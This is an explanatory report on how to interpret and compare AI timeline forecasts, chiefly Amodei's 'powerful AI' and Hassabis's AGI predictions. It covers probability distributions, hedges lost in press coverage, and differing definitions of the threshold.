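# Comparing expert forecasts of human-level and Nobel-level AI

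## Two forecasts and how to read a forecast of a date

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when AI will be able to do the mental work that people do. Two of the best-known forecasts come from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. When they appeared together in Davos in January 2026, the moderator restated what each had predicted a year earlier and asked whether he stood by it. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei had predicted a model working "at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields" by 2026 or 2027, and he replied that this would not turn out to be far off. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". This report calls the first system Nobel-level AI and the second human-level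 AI.

The three-year gap between Amodei's 2027 and Hassabis's 2030 means very little, because the two men named different events. An AI could reach one without the other: it might outdo laureates in chemistry and mathematics and still lack some ordinary human faculty. (Hassabis's standard also includes working robots, according to the fuller transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).) Hassabis also gave odds with his date, while Amodei gave none on that stage. "Even odds by 2030" marks the middle of a range of possible years, but "by 2026 or 2027" could mark the middle of a range, its early edge, or the most likely year in it.

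### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, a date, a probability, any conditions the forecaster attaches, and a way to check afterwards whether the event happened. Forecasts made on stage at conferences seldom include all five.

A good example of a usable event is the "Automated Coder", for which the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives dates. It is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company facing that choice is easier to picture than "AI transforms the economy", which is also a different kind of event from a machine first having some ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the first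 existence of a capability from its deployment, and both from its effects on society. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The date in a forecast can be ambiguous. "By 2027" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. "The end of the decade" means December 2029 to some people and December 2030 to others. A relative date also depends on when the forecast was made. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has since shortened his estimate to two to three years, which readers can't convert to calendar years unless they know when he said it.

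Speakers often use an adverb instead of a probability. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes Amodei in January 2025 calling 2026–2027 "most likely" and a month later writing "possibly by 2026 or 2027". One reader might take the first phrase to mean 70% and the second to mean 20%, while another might see no change.

A forecast's conditions are easy to miss because they sit in subordinate clauses. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that "if these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer", his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely. Scaling laws are the observed patterns by which AI systems improve as developers use more computing power on them. To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to estimate the chance that this trend continues. Suppose "likely" means 80%, the trend has a 70% chance of continuing,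 and the chance of success without it is 10%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A more sceptical reader who gives the trend a 40% chance and keeps the other numbers gets 38%.

The last part is a set of resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened. Public forecasts lack this part most often. Metaculus, a website where many people post probabilities for thousands of questions, will not accept a question without resolution criteria. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event occurred. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal.

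Even when people bet money on a forecast that sounds concrete, its terms can turn out to be unclear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

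A bigger example came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treats this as an announcement of arrival. Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, settles for "yes-ish", noting that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". People who had predicted "AGI by 2026" and people who had bet against it could both claim to be right.

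Sometimes an outsider has to make a forecast precise enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes Anthropic's company forecast of "powerful AI" and defines the term more sharply, so that events can prove the forecast true or false. It then estimates a probability of about 6% by early 2027. That estimate applies to Redwood's definition. Someone using a looser one could give a higher probability without disagreeing about what AI will do.

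### One forecast, four headlines

Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster predicts when an AI system will pass a named exam. A named panel sets and marks the exam, so it will be clear whether the system has passed. The invented numbers below show how she spreads her probability over the years.

| Year | Chance that it happens in this period | Cumulative probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
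| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 8% | 46% |
| 2030 | 6% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| Later, or never | 15% | |

The right-hand column gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability that the event has happened by a given date. If T is the year of the event, the entry for year y is F(y) = P(T ≤ y), which never falls from one year to the next. The median year is the first year in which the forecaster's cumulative probability reaches 50%. Here it is 2030, when the column goes from 46% to 52%. The modal year is the most likely year for the event, the one with the largest increase F(y) − F(y − 1). Here it is 2027.

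So the most likely year comes three years before the median, and the forecaster gives the event about a 25% chance of happening by the end of that year. The event cannot happen before today but can happen at any time afterwards, so the probability tends to pile up early and trail off over decades. Forecasters in this field rarely quote an average year because the long tail includes some probability that the event never happens, which leaves no average to compute. There is still a median if the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not to happen eventually.

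Now let a journalist put the year 2027 into a headline about this forecaster.

"By 2027" gives a deadline but no probability. Most readers will take it to mean "probably by 2027", which misreports someone who puts the probability at 26%, or at 8% if the journalist meant the start of 2027. Amodei's double date has the same problem, because "by 2026" and "by 2027" are separate claims, and in this table the second is more than three times as probable as the first.

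A person who predicts an event "around 2027" should put most of her probability close to that year, and an arrival in 2035 would count against her. This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but she gives 38% to the three years from 2026 to 2028 and 62% to everything later, so she does not expect the event around 2027.

"As early as 2027" describes her forecast accurately but commits her to almost nothing. It would also describe the forecast of someone who gave 2027 a 3% chance and had a median of 2060. If the AI they forecast hasn't arrived by the end of 2037, neither of them will have been wrong.

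"50% by 2027" gives a point in the right-hand column. She would reject it because her entry there is 26%. Of the four phrasings, it is the only one another forecaster can contradict with a number, and it is the easiest to score later.

A forecaster could truthfully say both "as early as 2027" and "roughly even odds by 2030" at the same time. Two people whose headline years are three years apart may therefore agree completely. Amodei and Hassabis do disagree, and said so on stage, but we can't tell how much from their headline years.

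Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. Daniel Kokotajlo leads forecasting at the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the group published in April 2025. Forethought reports his early 2026 forecast for AI that equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The distribution had its mode in 2028, a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval running from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord argues that no single year sums this up. He writes that academics hope people will hear a named year as a median, while most hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

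Newspapers have confused modal years with median years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland explains that the scenario's date matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved later, and 2027 was close to the team's modal year. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared that old modal year with dates produced from median settings in a new model the group released later. That comparison adds the gap between mode and median to any actual change in the forecast. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than a reader would get by counting from the 2027 in the scenario's title.

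Two forecasts are easier to compare when they give probabilities for the same event by the same date. In November 2026, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reduces their disagreement to whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research until AIs are more competent than any human expert, will happen before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, a gap of at least 30 percentage points, although "more competent" is open to interpretation. Patel also reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 and that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The thirteen years between those dates don't measure their disagreement, because full automation and superintelligence are different events.

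### Who makes these forecasts

Heads of AI companies see unreleased models and how fast their own laboratories are working, but they mostly forecast in interviews and essays, without resolution criteria, and they have a product to sell. Researchers in surveys all answer the same written questions, and thousands have done so for the organisation AI Impacts. Sarma and colleagues value such surveys for showing how widely opinion spreads, but warn that answers depend heavily on the wording and that no expert has a track record on this event. Superforecasters are people with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within a few years. That skill may not carry over to something unprecedented. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

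Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of anyone who wants to take part. They have a good record on short, well-specified questions. For AGI they must choose a checkable stand-in, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes their forecast dates earlier, because a narrow criterion is easier to meet than a broad one.

Builders of quantitative models derive a date by projecting trends in computing power or in the length of task that AI can complete. Their own forecasts can differ from the model's date. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's January 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's date. His forecast for AI at the level of top experts was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out some ways in which progress would speed up. Before quoting a date from such a group,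 it is worth checking whether it is the model's or the builder's.

### The order of the comparison

The order matters, because nobody can convert a remark into a probability before knowing which event it was about.

1. Write down exactly what each forecaster said, and when, with the hedges left in.
2. Check whether the forecasts are about the same event.
3. Turn the statements into probabilities by year.
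4. Set those probabilities beside surveys and expert panels, and read the wording of the questions.
5. Look for the assumptions, private information and incentives that could explain the gap.
6. Find out how earlier predictions of human-level AI turned out.
7. Score the forecasts that people have made since 2022.
8. Test the AI of late 2026 against each threshold, meaning the condition a system must meet for the event to count.
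9. Decide what the comparison supports, and name the evidence that would settle the rest.

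## Write down exactly what each forecaster said

Most readers meet a forecast in a news story, after a reporter has shortened it. Before comparing two forecasts, go back to the essay or the full transcript and copy each statement into a record with the same boxes every time:

- the day and the occasion
- the event, in the speaker's own words
- the date as spoken, with the calendar years beside it
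- the probability
- the hedges, such as "could", "maybe" or "my guess"
- the conditions
- the kind of source: the speaker's own text, a transcript, or somebody else's report

If the speaker gave no probability, the probability box stays empty. Guessing a number from their tone, such as 50%, belongs to a later step.

Transcripts of the same conversation can differ in ways that change a forecast. The World Economic Forum made its transcript of the Davos session with speech recognition and asks readers to check it against the audio. Gee (2026), in *Letters #314/315*, prints a tidier version. In the Forum's transcript, Amodei says "I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from models that do most or all of a software engineer's work. Gee's version omits the "I don't know". It also omits the word "entry-level" from a question about how many white-collar jobs AI will remove, which makes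 the forecast in that question far more drastic. The rougher transcript is usually better for recording a forecaster's exact words, because editors who tidy speech tend to cut hedges first.

### The Davos exchange

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated at Davos. She had interviewed Amodei and Hassabis in Paris in February 2025, and her reminders of what they had said there were fair but firmer than their original words. Neither man restored his hedges. She told Amodei he had said "we'll have a model" at the level of a Nobel laureate by 2026 or 2027. In Gee's transcript of the Paris conversation, he said "my guess is that we'll get that in 2026 or 2027". She told Hassabis he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He had said "maybe a 50% chance in five years", and then "perhaps by the end of the decade".

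Amodei didn't name a year in his answer. He said it was hard to know exactly when something would happen, but that he could easily imagine it taking a few years and could hardly imagine it taking longer. Some minutes later, while explaining a different forecast about jobs, he said AI that is better than humans at everything might arrive in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". Counted from January 2026, that is early 2027 to early 2028 or a bit beyond, slightly later than the forecast he had just stood by.

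Hassabis accepted the moderator's even odds by the end of the decade, but later spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away". These statements are inconsistent, because five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, and even odds by the end of 2030 put half the probability before that range begins. He was speaking on stage and probably hadn't worked out the dates. The record should include both statements rather than an average of them.

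When Amodei told Hassabis "I prefer your timelines" during the session, he meant that he would like the world to have five to ten years to prepare. The remark does not belong in the record because it sounds like agreement with Hassabis's forecast. Amodei added that Hassabis might be right and he himself might be wrong, and that hedge is worth copying.

### Amodei's statements

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) defined "powerful AI" and gave the earliest year it could arrive. In February 2025, Anthropic published a statement about the Paris AI summit. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, and the table's wording for that row comes from the summary on Anthropic's website. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a few days after Davos. The last row relies on Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100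 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, an article about his remarks when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

| When and where | Event | Date given | Probability and hedges | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | "as early as 2026" | No probability; "could"; might take "much longer" | None |
| February 2025, Paris stage | A model that does anything a human can do remotely, at Nobel level across many fields | 2026 or 2027 | No probability; "my guess" | AI must be speeding up AI development markedly by the end of 2025 |
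| February 2025, company statement | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 2026 or 2027; no later than 2030 | "Possibly" for the first date, "almost certainly" for the second | None |
| March 2025, company recommendations | "Powerful AI systems" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | No probability; "we expect" | None |
| January 2026, Davos | AI "better than humans at everything" | One to two years (2027 to early 2028), maybe a little longer | No probability; "might", "maybe" | Depends on how fast AI speeds up AI research |
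| January 2026, essay | "Powerful AI", defined as in 2024 | One to two years; the next few years | "Decent chance" for the first, "very strong chance" for the second | None for these odds |
| November 2026, stock-market debut | None | None | None | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" for safety |

The dates in this table hardly change over two years, but the strength of the wording does. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026, warned that it might take much longer, and set the question of timing aside for the rest of the essay. By March 2025 Anthropic was writing "we expect", and its web summary wrongly credits that expectation to the essay. The company may well have held the stronger view by March, since Amodei had told the Paris audience that 2026 or 2027 was his guess. But anyone who trusted the citation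 would have dated that view five months too early, and newspapers can make the same kind of mistake.

The January 2026 essay contains a subtler slip. In it, Amodei cites his 2024 essay for the claim that the technology might be "as little as 1–2 years away". The 2024 essay said "as early as 2026", which was one to two years away in October 2024. Fifteen months later, "1–2 years away" means 2027 or the start of 2028. A reader notices this shift of about a year only by writing down both the relative date and the calendar date.

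That essay is still the best single source for Amodei's view because he says how confident he is in each timeline. He sees a "decent chance" that the technology arrives in one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it arrives in the next few. He also claims, more boldly, that if the exponential trend in AI abilities continues, "which is not certain", AI must be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He sets a similar condition, about scaling laws, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In a footnote to the essay, he distinguishes the technology's arrival from its effects on society, which he thinks may take a few years longer.

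The Paris entry has the most useful condition, because Amodei named in advance what would change his mind. He said his dates were on track if, by the end of 2025, AI was raising the productivity of AI development by 50% or even doubling it. If progress was a lot slower, he would think there was a substantial chance that Hassabis was right.

His more recent statements include few dates. According to Kankar (2026), he said in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026 that the country of geniuses was approaching, within what the report calls "a limited time horizon". In the November remarks, as Open Magazine quotes them, he promises to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" but gives no year. The missing dates don't mean that he has withdrawn the January forecast. But the promise affects how to read that forecast, because a company that deliberately slows down may reach the same point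 later.

### Hassabis's statements

Hassabis has consistently forecast the same event, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, which he calls AGI. His dates for it have moved a great deal. Several entries come from press reports, so the table has a column for the kind of source. The fullest account for mid-2026 is *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from 澎湃新闻, the Shanghai news outlet known in English as The Paper.

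| When and where | Date as given | Calendar years | Probability | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Paris | Five years, "perhaps by the end of the decade" | 2030 | "Maybe" 50% | Transcript |
| January 2026, Davos | End of the decade (the moderator's words) | 2030 | 50%, which he accepted | Transcript |
| January 2026, Davos | "Five to 10 years" | 2031–2036 | None | Transcript |
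| April 2026, interview | Within five years | By spring 2031 | "Very likely", in translation | News report |
| June 2026, Stanford | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029–2031, or 2028–2032 at the widest | None | News report |
| October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None | News reports |

His two latest forecasts are ranges without probabilities, so he could have meant that "two to three years" had a 50% chance of being right, or a 90% chance. His direct quotation in the October profile, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", shows the direction of the change but not its size.

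The April entry may therefore be the most informative of the year, although it gets less attention than the shrinking ranges. If the Chinese report translated Hassabis accurately, he went from even odds to "very likely" in about three months, for deadlines only a few months apart (the end of 2030 and the spring of 2031). A record of the ranges alone would leave out this change in his confidence.

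Sources disagree about how Hassabis's forecast changed. Kanchwala notes that outlets cite different earlier figures and calls the trajectory disputed. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts the change to three to five years at the start of 2026, when he was still saying five to ten at Davos. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* takes another range from an interview with the news site Semafor. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* gives five to ten years but doesn't date the interview, so the figure is nearly useless for tracking a change.

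Hassabis's forecasts also haven't moved steadily in one direction. In May 2023, he thought human-level AI might be "just a few years" away, according to Bove (2023), *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. If "a few" meant three to five, his forecast was 2026 to 2028, earlier than any he gave in Paris or Davos.

### The gap between them

At Davos, Amodei's forecast of one to two years ended in January 2028, and Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years began three years later, in January 2031. The latest dates in their ranges, 2028 and 2036, were eight years apart. Hassabis's October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. It begins about nine months after Amodei's January range ends, and its latest date is less than two years after Amodei's.

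Hassabis's and Amodei's dates are much closer than they were at the start of the year, almost entirely because Hassabis changed his. Amodei's calendar dates have, if anything, slipped a little later. This is an imperfect comparison, because it uses what one man said in October and what the other said in January, and the two are still forecasting different events. Amodei's "maybe a little longer" could also be enough to close the remaining nine-month gap.

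Other leaders in the field are much further apart. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had already described the world as beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards "superintelligence". That was months before his company's talk of an AGI era. At the other end is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found his own AI company. He told a Davos audience that the industry would "never" reach human-level intelligence with LLMs, or with text as the only training material. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.)

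LeCun's "never" belongs in the box for conditions because he was ruling out a method. His own company is trying to reach human-level AI another way, by using video to build models of the physical world. If that worked in 2030, it would not contradict his statement. A list that put "LeCun: never" beside "Hassabis: 2028 or 2029" would present his opinion about a method as if it were a forecast of a date.

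### How reports change a forecast

Kahn's article in *Fortune* is careful for a magazine article. It includes Hassabis's 50% estimate, his definition of AGI and his timeline of five to ten years. The table compares the article with what the speakers said in the joint session.

| Subject | Davos transcript | Kahn's report |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | AI "might" be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of the work | AI "would replace the work of all software developers within a year" |
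| Amodei's main forecast | Better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years", maybe a little longer | "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years |
| Jobs | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs "could be gone" in one to five years | Half of white-collar jobs "would disappear within five years" |
| Hassabis's odds | 50% by the end of the decade | 50% chance that AGI "might be achieved within the decade" |

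The reworded versions in the first three rows omit the hedges. They also expand the claims about software and jobs, while narrowing the main forecast from everything to scientific research. Dropping "entry-level" matters most, because it extends a forecast about junior staff to all office workers. The wording in the last row changes only slightly, but "by the end of the decade" means 2030 at the latest, while a reader in January 2026 could take "within the decade" to mean the next ten years.

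Kahn attributes Hassabis's odds to the joint session, but of Amodei's remarks he writes only that Amodei "told an audience at Davos". Amodei also spoke elsewhere that week, including to Bloomberg, and may have been blunter there. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Kahn misquoted him, but the article isn't a reliable source for what Amodei said to Hassabis.

Headlines distort forecasts more than articles do. In its February 2025 statement, Anthropic gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027". Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns* reposted a VentureBeat story about that statement. The story gives both years, but in its headline, AI "will match" a country of geniuses "by 2026", with both "possibly" and 2027 left out.

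A headline can also turn a thought experiment into a prediction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to suppose that a country of geniuses appeared around 2027 and to "imagine, say, 50 million people" more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He uses the number in an analogy about national security. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, predicts that 50 million laureates' worth of intelligence will sit in each AI cluster. The article keeps the word "may" when it reports his estimate that powerful AI is one to two years away, but it omits his warning that it could be considerably further off.

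Other reports keep the date but change the event being forecast. Amodei writes that he dislikes the term AGI, yet the Davos session at which he defended his forecast was titled "The Day After AGI". Fast Company (2024) presented his 2024 essay as an account of superintelligence and said he called it "strong AI", but his term was "powerful AI". Anthropic expected powerful AI to "emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027, and Semafor reported this as Amodei expecting it to "reach consumers as early as next year". That is a bolder forecast, because a laboratory can have a system for months before selling it.

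Reports can also turn even odds into a definite date. LeoDex's *Google DeepMind CEO* has "AGI arriving by 2030" in its headline. If that rests on the 50% Hassabis gave in Paris and accepted at Davos, the headline omits the equal chance that AGI does not arrive by then. The headline of 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) changes his October range of "two to three years" to "as early as 2028", which keeps only the early end. 程 opens with a sentence in quotation marks that says, in effect, that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), which names the interviewer as Ben Cohen, reports only that Hassabis believes it "may" appear in that time.

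Sometimes two reports differ on what event a forecaster described. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only the science of an earlier period must rediscover what Einstein found. According to Kanchwala, the AI's knowledge stops at 1911 and it must derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. According to 程, its knowledge stops before 1901 and it must produce the papers of 1905, including special relativity. Hassabis may have described both versions on different occasions. An AI could pass one test and fail the other, so the record needs two entries until someone finds Hassabis's own words for each.

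## Check whether the forecasts are about the same event

Once you have a record of what each person said, the next step is to check whether they were forecasting the same event, before comparing dates. The label AGI is not enough to establish that. A speaker on the World Economic Forum's podcast about the Davos session explained AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human being's. That is a fair summary for a general audience, but it can't be used to decide whether a forecast came true, because it doesn't specify which tasks, which human being or how well the system must perform.

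### Questions to ask about a threshold

- Which tasks count: paid work, all mental work, scientific research, or a fixed set of tests?
- Must the AI do many of them, most of them or all of them?
- Which people must it match: a typical person, a skilled worker, the best specialist alive, or a Nobel laureate?
- Does physical work count?
- How fast and how cheap must it be?
- How long must it work without help?
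- Is it enough for one such system to exist in a laboratory, or must people be using it widely?
- Who decides?

AI could do "most" mental work decades before it does "all" of it. If mental work comes in 100 kinds, for example, and an AI masters 95 of them by 2028 and the last five by 2045, the two milestones are seventeen years apart. In discussing how to measure progress, Sarma and colleagues similarly note that an AI that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to human level or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

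Sometimes one threshold includes everything another requires. For example, any AI that can do all mental work and also control a robot can do all mental work. The harder event can't happen first, so nobody should give it a higher probability of happening by any given year. Suppose one person's median for the harder event is 2030 and another person's median for the easier event is 2035. The first person's median for the easier event should then be 2030 or earlier, so the two disagree even though they named different events. When neither threshold includes the other, the dates alone can't show whether two people disagree.

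### Amodei's "powerful AI"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists six properties of powerful AI, which this report calls Nobel-level AI. He repeated the list almost unchanged fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so his written forecasts from 2024 and 2026 are about the same event.

The best-known property is intelligence. The AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", and Amodei's examples are biology, programming, maths, engineering and writing. It should be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. There is no Nobel Prize for maths, programming or engineering, so "Nobel Prize winner" must be shorthand for somebody at the top of a field. The AI could be weak in some fields, since the requirement is only "most", and Amodei doesn't explain which fields are relevant. In a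 footnote he includes learning, planning and creativity in "intelligence", so a system with encyclopedic knowledge but no ideas of its own would probably not qualify.

A stricter requirement gets less attention. The AI must have every "interface" that a person working remotely has, including video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It must use them for tasks such as ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions, all with a skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". This requirement doesn't include the allowance for weak fields. Read literally, it would exclude an AI that is better at biology than every living biologist but bad at ordering lab supplies.

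The AI must also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It doesn't need a body, but it must be able to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The last two properties are about quantity. The hardware that trained the AI must be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies must be able to work separately or together. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much mental work as ten million people. Amodei notes that AI systems already read and wrote at about this speed in 2024, so speed wasn't the hard part of his forecast.

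Amodei wrote his list of six properties to give an essay about the future a clear starting point. It works well for that, but less well as resolution criteria, because he names no judge and doesn't explain whether a system with five of the six properties would count.

His spoken versions are looser, and some are harder to meet. In Paris he forecast a model that could do anything a human can do remotely, at Nobel level across many fields. At Davos, according to Gee's transcript, he forecast AI "better than humans at everything", which taken literally includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. He has also said that he likes the name "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which suggests something narrower than any of these. The written list is the best guide to what he means by powerful AI, and a forecast he worded differently needs its own row in the record.

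An AI could also do work worthy of a Nobel Prize without being Nobel-level AI in this sense. The goal of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which Sarma and colleagues trace to a 2016 article by Hiroaki Kitano, is to build an AI that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries. One great discovery in chemistry would be strong evidence that an AI had met that challenge, but it wouldn't show whether the same AI could write a novel.

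### Hassabis's human-level AI

Hassabis explains human-level AI, which he calls AGI, most fully in print in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, a Google executive. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He argues that we won't know we have built a fully general system until it can do everything we know a brain can do.

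In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis insists that human-level AI must have all human capabilities, "and I mean all", not just those of a typical person. He wants an AI that can do more than solve a hard equation. It should be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new kind of art, as Picasso and Mozart did. When Kantrowitz objected that people would call this superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans have done all of these things, and that superintelligence would mean going beyond what any human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

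His reply is consistent with his definition, but no single human has had all the abilities it requires. Einstein, for example, didn't compose like Mozart. One system with all of these abilities would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived, so "human-level" understates its abilities.

Hassabis also requires consistency. In *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of an event at the Indian Institute of Science, he complains that AI systems can win gold medals at the maths Olympiad and still fail on fairly simple problems worded a certain way. He argues that a true general intelligence shouldn't be "jagged" like that. He also lists continual learning and long-term planning among the missing abilities.

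Hassabis is less clear about whether the AI needs a body. He defined AGI by cognitive capabilities alone in the interview with Manyika. He added "physical intelligence" when he spoke to Kantrowitz, with elite athletes as his example, and he counted robotics as part of AGI on the Davos stage. He has therefore described two versions of the event, and the one that includes robotics is harder to achieve.

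This might help explain why, in January, he spoke of five to ten years even though he also accepted even odds by the end of the decade. The moderator's question about even odds mentioned only cognitive capabilities. When he told Kantrowitz five to ten years, he had just added athletes and robots to the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because he also gave the longer range on the Davos stage without attaching it to any list.

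A forecaster's date may change because their definition has changed. Hassabis told the Bangalore audience in February that his definition "has never changed". By May, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, which he attributed to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. If both statements are accurate, his dates moved earlier because he expected faster progress, not because he had lowered his standard.

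### The Einstein test

Hassabis's best-known proposal for testing AGI is the Einstein test, in which an AI must rediscover one of Einstein's theories using only what people knew before a cut-off year. Press reports disagreed about the details because Hassabis has described more than one version. The version from Hassabis and Manyika has a 1910 cut-off and requires the AI to rediscover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. At IISc he moved the cut-off to 1911. In an interview that spring he chose 1901 and special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of how measurements of space and time depend on motion.

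It isn't obvious which version is harder. An AI with a 1910 cut-off would have special relativity in its training data, along with Einstein's idea from 1907 that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. But Einstein himself needed eight more years to get from that idea to the finished theory. An AI with a 1901 cut-off would have none of his papers on relativity, though physicists such as Hendrik Lorentz had already worked out some of the equations.

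Running the test would be difficult. The developer would have to remove every trace of later physics from the training text, including modern introductions to old books. The developer would also have much less text than usual, because it would all have to date from before 1911, so an AI might fail because it had too little to learn from. Somebody would have to decide how many attempts to allow, because if the AI produced a million theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done part of the work. Hassabis has not set rules for any of this in these interviews.

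In Bangalore he called it a true test of "a full AGI system", but he set a higher standard in the interview with Manyika. There he wants several examples of invention before he would consider a system a candidate, such as a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful or a board game as elegant as Go. He then wants exhaustive testing for "flaws or holes", so an AI that rediscovered relativity could still fail if it couldn't learn a new card game.

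A system could meet either man's threshold without meeting the other's. If it had every human mental ability but was slow and needed a whole data centre to run one copy, it would meet Hassabis's threshold but not Amodei's. An AI that ran in millions of copies and beat the top people in most fields, but could never invent a new kind of art, might meet only Amodei's. Hassabis's threshold still looks harder to meet because it requires every human mental ability, and that may partly explain his later date.

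### Other definitions in use

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Counting tasks, hours or wages could each give a different answer.

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines several levels of performance instead of a single threshold. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and higher levels compare the AI with the top 10%, the top 1% and everyone. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale, so a very capable system can still work only as a tool.

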